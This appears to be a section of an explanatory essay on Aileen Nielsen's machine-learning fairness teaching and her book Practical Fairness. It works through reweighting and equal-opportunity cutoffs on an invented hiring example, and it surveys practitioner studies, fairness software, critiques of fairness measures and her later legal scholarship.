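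The evidence from 2018 supports the objection. Only 21% of the practitioners surveyed by Holstein and colleagues said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, while 36% said it gave none at all. Interviewees often did fairness work in their own time. Many could not get individual data on sex or race. One hiring team built a tool that guessed both from people's names and internet addresses, but dropped it because it was too unreliable. The researchers had sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias, so these people were probably unusually motivated, and the average team may have done less.

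Conditions have improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had usually improvised. Since 2023, more participants have reported established procedures, and some teams now look for bias while they are still defining the problem. Training and organisational support are still uneven. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it is a better guide to what practitioners say they do than to whether their products became fairer.

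Lending is a better test of the objection, because US lenders have been legally barred from discriminating for about 50 years. In interviews by Black and colleagues, everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses, a method the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had indicated was acceptable. They still lack comparable methods for most other protected attributes, such as disability.

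Nielsen's method assumes that the same analyst can trace a problem from the finished model back to the data. An analyst in her audience could not have done that alone at the many lenders that separate the people who build models from the people who test them for discrimination. These lenders want to keep race out of the building process, so the builders may not see the data on race or even the test results. One engineer described builders who learned that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Some lenders have begun to let the building team run the tests after it has finished its best-performing model.

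Even the specialists can lack the authority to make changes. Executives can reject a fairer model if they think it costs too much, and some modelling teams refuse to accept any loss of performance. One interviewee said the firm would not do these reviews without the legal risk. Interviewees attributed the legal pressure mostly to regular inspections by regulators, and much less to private lawsuits.

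The objection is right that an analyst with a good audit often cannot get a model changed, but it is weaker as a reason to skip the audit. Some of Holstein's interviewees wanted figures because they had trouble convincing colleagues that a problem existed, and a comparison like 20% against 90% takes little time once the data is available. Analysts may need legal advice first, though, since a lawyer in the lending study warned that testing when the law doesn't require it can create legal risk for the firm. The pressure on lenders may also be weakening. Since the interviews, the Bureau has removed disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still covers it.

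## The 2020 talk on fairness software and the book Practical Fairness

In 2018 Nielsen mostly taught programmers to look for discrimination in their own projects. Her November 2020 talk at PyData Global, *Open Source Fairness*, was about code that reduces it. She complained in the abstract that "there isn't much clear guidance on how to operationalize it into actual code". She promised to explain a few basic fairness algorithms and their open-source implementations (code that anyone may read and reuse), and to review recent developments in law and engineering.

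In the preface to *Practical Fairness*, which came out the next month, Nielsen mentioned "myriad open source options" for fairness software from researchers and technology companies. But beginners found it hard to get started, and most industries had no agreed practice for even the most basic problems. Students were better served than working programmers. Stanford, for example, had a lecture in 2020 on reweighting, one of the book's methods.

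Another talk by Nielsen, given in a company speaker series at Thomson Reuters, shows why programmers needed guidance. Simons reports on it in *Addressing issues of fairness and bias in AI*. The talk probably dates from late 2020, since it deals with that summer's dispute over A-level grades in Britain. Nielsen told the audience that there were at least 25 definitions of fairness and that "most methods are achieving only one". She also warned that a method could introduce new discrimination, and that nobody could guarantee a limit on how much it would reduce accuracy. Even a model that passes its tests can fail elsewhere. In her example, a bank finds no discrimination by its credit algorithm in one region, then sells it to a bank in another region, where it harms some groups badly.

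The "Meet the Expert" session was less technical. O'Reilly told viewers to bring questions, a pen and paper. It promised to explain what unfairness in AI looks like, how it arises and how to address it, and mentioned no code or software in the description.

### Reweighting the training data

The two examples here come from the contents of *Practical Fairness*, because the abstract of *Open Source Fairness* names no algorithms. The numbers in them are invented. The book groups methods by when they act. *Pre-processing* changes the data before training, *in-processing* changes the training itself, and *post-processing* changes the model's outputs.

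Reweighting, in chapter 4, is a pre-processing method. It gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome become statistically independent. The documentation for AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit that IBM released in 2018 and that Nielsen uses in the chapter, spells it "reweighing". AI Fairness 360's *aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.Reweighing* credits the technique to a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

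weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of people who would be in that combination if group and outcome were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually are. In the earlier hiring example, half of the 100 applicants are women and the company hires 40% of applicants, so hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of applicants if sex and hiring were unrelated. They make up only 10%, so each hired woman counts double.

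| | People | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men hired | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 20 / 50, or 40%, for both women and men. Nobody's record has changed, and the programmer can leave sex out of the model's inputs.

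This works well against some proxies. Suppose 40 of the men and 10 of the women mention a football club, and the managers ignored this. In the original data, 52% of the people who mention a club got the job, against 28% of the others, only because most of them are men. A program trained on this data could learn to favor people who mention a club. With the weights, both rates are 40%, so mentioning a club no longer predicts who got the job.

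But a model trained on data with equal rates can still be unfair. Suppose the managers had instead rejected everyone with a career gap and nobody else, as the program described earlier did. That rule would fit every record perfectly, whatever the records' weights, so the trained model would hire the same 30 men and 10 women as before, for an impact ratio of 0.33.

In chapter 4, Nielsen argued for pre-processing by noting that many people regard it as the most flexible place to intervene. She said that, done well, it makes careless people who use the data later less likely to cause discrimination, and it lets analysts measure fairness in both the altered data and the model's results. The career-gap example shows why analysts need to measure the results as well as the data.

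Tests of these methods support her warning that they come without guarantees. Chen, Zhang, Sarro and Harman (2023) tried 17 ways of reducing bias. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) reports that these improved fairness in only 46% of cases and worsened both fairness and performance in 25%. Pre-processing methods produced an improvement in 24% to 59% of cases, depending on the measure.

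### Equality of opportunity and the finished model

An analyst who receives a finished model from a vendor can't reweight its training data. In chapter 6, Nielsen wrote that readers who found this situation unrealistic had probably not worked in the real world for long. Her example was COMPAS, commercial software that many US states use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The predictions can affect bail, sentencing and parole.

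One of the chapter's post-processing methods aims for *equality of opportunity*, which requires the organisation to accept qualified people from each group at the same rate. The analyst doesn't change the model but changes how the organisation uses the model's scores, usually by setting a different cutoff for each group.

Suppose 30 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women in the hiring example are qualified, and the company hires everyone who scores above a single cutoff. The analyst then lowers the cutoff for women.

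| | Men | Women, same cutoff | Women, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants hired | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of hires who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 64% |

With the lower cutoff, a qualified woman has the same chance of being hired as a qualified man, and the impact ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.83. But a woman the company hires is now less likely to be qualified than a man it hires, which was not true before. Better cutoffs would not solve this, because when the share of qualified people differs between groups and the model makes mistakes, no set of decisions can equalise both error rates across groups and also make hires from every group equally likely to be qualified.

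The method also has practical problems. The company now hires 55 people, so if it has only 40 jobs, it must raise both cutoffs. The company also has to know each applicant's sex when it makes the decision, which reweighting does not require. US employers probably can't use the method, because the ban on adjusting employment test scores by sex also covers different cutoffs.

It also depends on knowing who is qualified, and companies rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. If the analyst treats the managers' past decisions as the record of who was qualified, the career-gap rule gets a perfect score because it accepts all 30 "qualified" men and all 10 "qualified" women. Cooper and Abrams (2021) similarly argue in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that equality of opportunity in lending relies on labels that may wrongly mark Black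 borrowers as likely defaulters.

### Fairness software in 2025 and 2026

Programmers can still get tools for both methods, and conferences still teach them to beginners. At PyCon US in May 2025, *AI with a Conscience* (Kandi, 2025) offered newcomers a demonstration of Fairlearn, a free Python library. The abstract lists equal opportunity among the fairness measures and names two tools for reducing bias. GridSearch trains several models on differently adjusted versions of the data and lets the user choose among them. ThresholdOptimizer sets separate cutoffs for groups after training, as in the table above.

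Holistic AI's *Pre-processing Methods*, the documentation for another open-source package, also covers reweighting. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a chapter in an open textbook on responsible machine learning, covers relabelling and representation learning, both of which Nielsen covered in chapter 4 of *Practical Fairness*. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026) contains the notes for a lecture in a spring 2026 Harvard course on economics and computation.

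These courses and manuals are good evidence that the methods are still used in teaching, but weaker evidence that every package is still maintained. Nielsen warned readers that her selection was a snapshot of convenient tools and "not necessarily the best". Her main aim was to help readers organise their thinking, and that part of the book should last longer than the code.

### From the outlines to the book

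The publisher's description of the book repeats the opening sentence of the 2018 outlines almost word for word. Both warn of growing evidence that companies and governments are repeating existing biases through their widespread use of machine learning. The book's chapters are also in a similar order to the earlier sessions.

| Subject in the earlier talks | Chapter in the book | Examples of what the chapter covers |
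|---|---|---|
| Data discovery | 3, "Fair Data" | Accurate measurement, sampling, matching the data to the question |
| Processing | 4, "Fairness Pre-Processing" | Relabelling, reweighting |
| Modelling | 5, "Fairness In-Processing" | Adversarial debiasing, model selection |
| Black-box audit | 7, "Model Auditing for Fairness and Discrimination" | Deciding what to audit, counterfactual tests, indirect influence |
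| Privacy leaks | 9, "ML Models and Privacy" | Membership attacks |
| Law | 12, "Laws for Machine Learning" | Data protection, facial recognition, chatbots |

The match is looser than the table suggests. In 2018 the processing stage was about damage that analysts cause by accident when they clean data and build new columns, but most of chapter 4 is about altering data on purpose to remove discrimination. Similarly, Nielsen's 2018 advice on modelling was to choose a model carefully and inspect it, whereas most of chapter 5 covers ways to change how a model learns. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model is trained to predict people's sex from the first model's output, and the training penalises the first model whenever the second is correct.

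Other chapters in *Practical Fairness* cover topics that the outlines barely cover or omit. Chapter 6 treats post-processing separately from auditing. Chapter 10 covers security, including poisoning attacks, in which someone plants bad examples in the training data, and evasion attacks, in which someone disguises an input to fool a finished model. Chapter 11 covers product design and deployment, including dark patterns (interfaces that trick users), products that work better for privileged people, and keeping track of who uses a system after its sale, which is where the bank in her Thomson Reuters talk went wrong.

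Nielsen used the word "fairness" broadly in the book. Chapter 2 has measures of equity, privacy and security. Several chapters are about ways to treat users badly other than discrimination, so the book is broader than a reader who knew only the talks would expect.

She also dropped R, which the 2018 tutorial had included, and used only Python in the book because so much of the open-source work on fairness was in that language. She regretted leaving out good work in R, Java and MATLAB. She also favoured larger packages backed by an organisation, which probably helped beginners but excluded some smaller projects she found interesting.

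### The book's premises and the politics of choosing a measure

Nielsen began chapter 1 with three questions that she thought every society must answer: who gets what, how do we decide who gets what, and who decides who decides? She called the answers rules of allocation, decision and political authority. She wrote that software engineers rarely discuss these questions in meetings but help to answer them every day. In the hiring example, the career-gap rule is an answer to the second question and largely determines the answer to the first. The third question is whether a programmer, a manager, a software vendor or a legislature should have chosen the rule.

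That is an openly political question, but in the preface she wrote that she had "tried to avoid politics and ideology". She wanted to increase fairness "in cases of obvious injustice", and assumed that readers shared a basic wish for equal opportunities and fair treatment, for technology that respects autonomy and privacy, and for more secure results.

Most people probably do share those wishes, but that doesn't tell a programmer which cutoff to use. With a single cutoff, the company in the example can point out in its defence that 80% of its hires in each group are qualified. A qualified woman can answer that she was half as likely to be hired as a qualified man. Both statements are correct, and the company has to decide which matters more. Johari therefore calls choosing a fairness measure a normative decision that technical optimisation can't settle.

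Cooper and Abrams find further value judgements in the mathematics. Researchers often say that fairness reduces accuracy but seldom that accuracy reduces fairness, so fairness is the goal that has to be justified. Nielsen's warning about lost accuracy follows this pattern, and it can mislead when the labels are biased. The career-gap model agrees with the managers' past decisions 100% of the time, so any fairer model will look less accurate, even if it picks better workers. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) presents evidence that fairness constraints can improve decisions and that common models worsen the bias in their training data.

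Cooper and Abrams also question whether collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. Their objection is relevant to Nielsen's 2018 advice to balance the data. More records help when a model has been trained on too little data about a group, but collecting them puts the burden on people who may have good reasons not to hand over more information.

Some critics doubt that better measures would help much. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys objections to technical fixes from philosophy, feminist studies, law and other fields outside computing. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. For example, a risk score with equal error rates can still lead to unequal treatment if judges follow it for some defendants and ignore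 it for others. Narayanan also thinks that a focus on discrimination is too narrow to capture the harms of automated decisions, and that researchers should study the organisations and politics around them.

Nielsen anticipated part of this criticism. She conceded in the preface that the topic had a political flavour, and she called there for legal, economic and social solutions that go beyond technical fixes. She was also open about supporting causes that are not neutral. She pledged half her royalties to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that had sued over online discrimination research, and the other half to Mercy for Animals, which she praised for working to expand definitions of fairness.

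Her reply works better against Narayanan than against Johari. Laws and institutions can supply what a statistical fix lacks, and her chapters on product design and law cover some of this. But a programmer still has to choose a measure before running the code, and calling the injustice obvious doesn't determine which one. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) suggest a workable standard: developers should make the trade-offs consciously, and where the law sets no priority, a well-considered choice should count as "fair enough". A reader could follow that advice using Nielsen's book, but would have to give up the idea that the choice is apolitical.

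### Nielsen's articles of 2025

Nielsen later became a legal academic. Harvard Law School lists her as a visiting assistant professor for 2025–2026, teaching privacy law and torts (civil wrongs for which people can sue). Two of her 2025 articles relate directly to her advice to programmers.

According to Johari, she argues in "AI's Categorical Fairness" that the AI fairness movement uncritically adopted US discrimination law as both its moral foundation and its technical framework. That law sorts people into categories such as race and sex. A model can treat each category acceptably and still harm people who belong to two of them. Suppose 25 Black women, 25 Black men, 25 white women and 25 white men apply for a job, and the company hires 8 of the Black women and 13 from each of the other groups. The impact ratio is 0.81 for both sex and race, which passes the usual threshold. But the company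 hires only 32% of the Black women, compared with 52% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.62.

This revises her earlier position, because the talks and much of the book start from the categories she now criticises. Some of the practical advice still applies. An analyst can tell reweighting software to treat Black women as a separate group, but each further division makes the groups smaller and the estimates less reliable. Reweighting cannot correct for disadvantages that nobody recorded, such as having grown up poor.

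"Too Accurate A.I." concerns harm from models that work well, which the outlines barely cover. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society, Nielsen argues that overly accurate AI could soon cause "substantial particularized harms to individuals as well as widely dispersed costs to society". The centre adds that accurate AI might also be part of the solution. In a hypothetical case of such harm, an employer's program could correctly infer that a worker is pregnant before she has told anyone.

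Equality of opportunity can't detect this kind of harm, because a perfectly accurate model accepts every qualified person in every group and so always meets the criterion. The article therefore extends the book's concern with privacy more than it revises the fairness methods. It gives programmers a reason to ask, before checking a model's error rates, whether they should make the prediction at all.

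Her work on privacy torts deals with what happens after such a system causes harm. In *Algorithms and the Privacy Torts*, Nielsen (2025) finds that courts generally accept that an algorithm's conduct can amount to an intrusion or a disclosure, but are more sceptical when an algorithm is the only audience. A person whose secrets reached a company's software but no human reader may therefore struggle to win a claim that depends on publicity.
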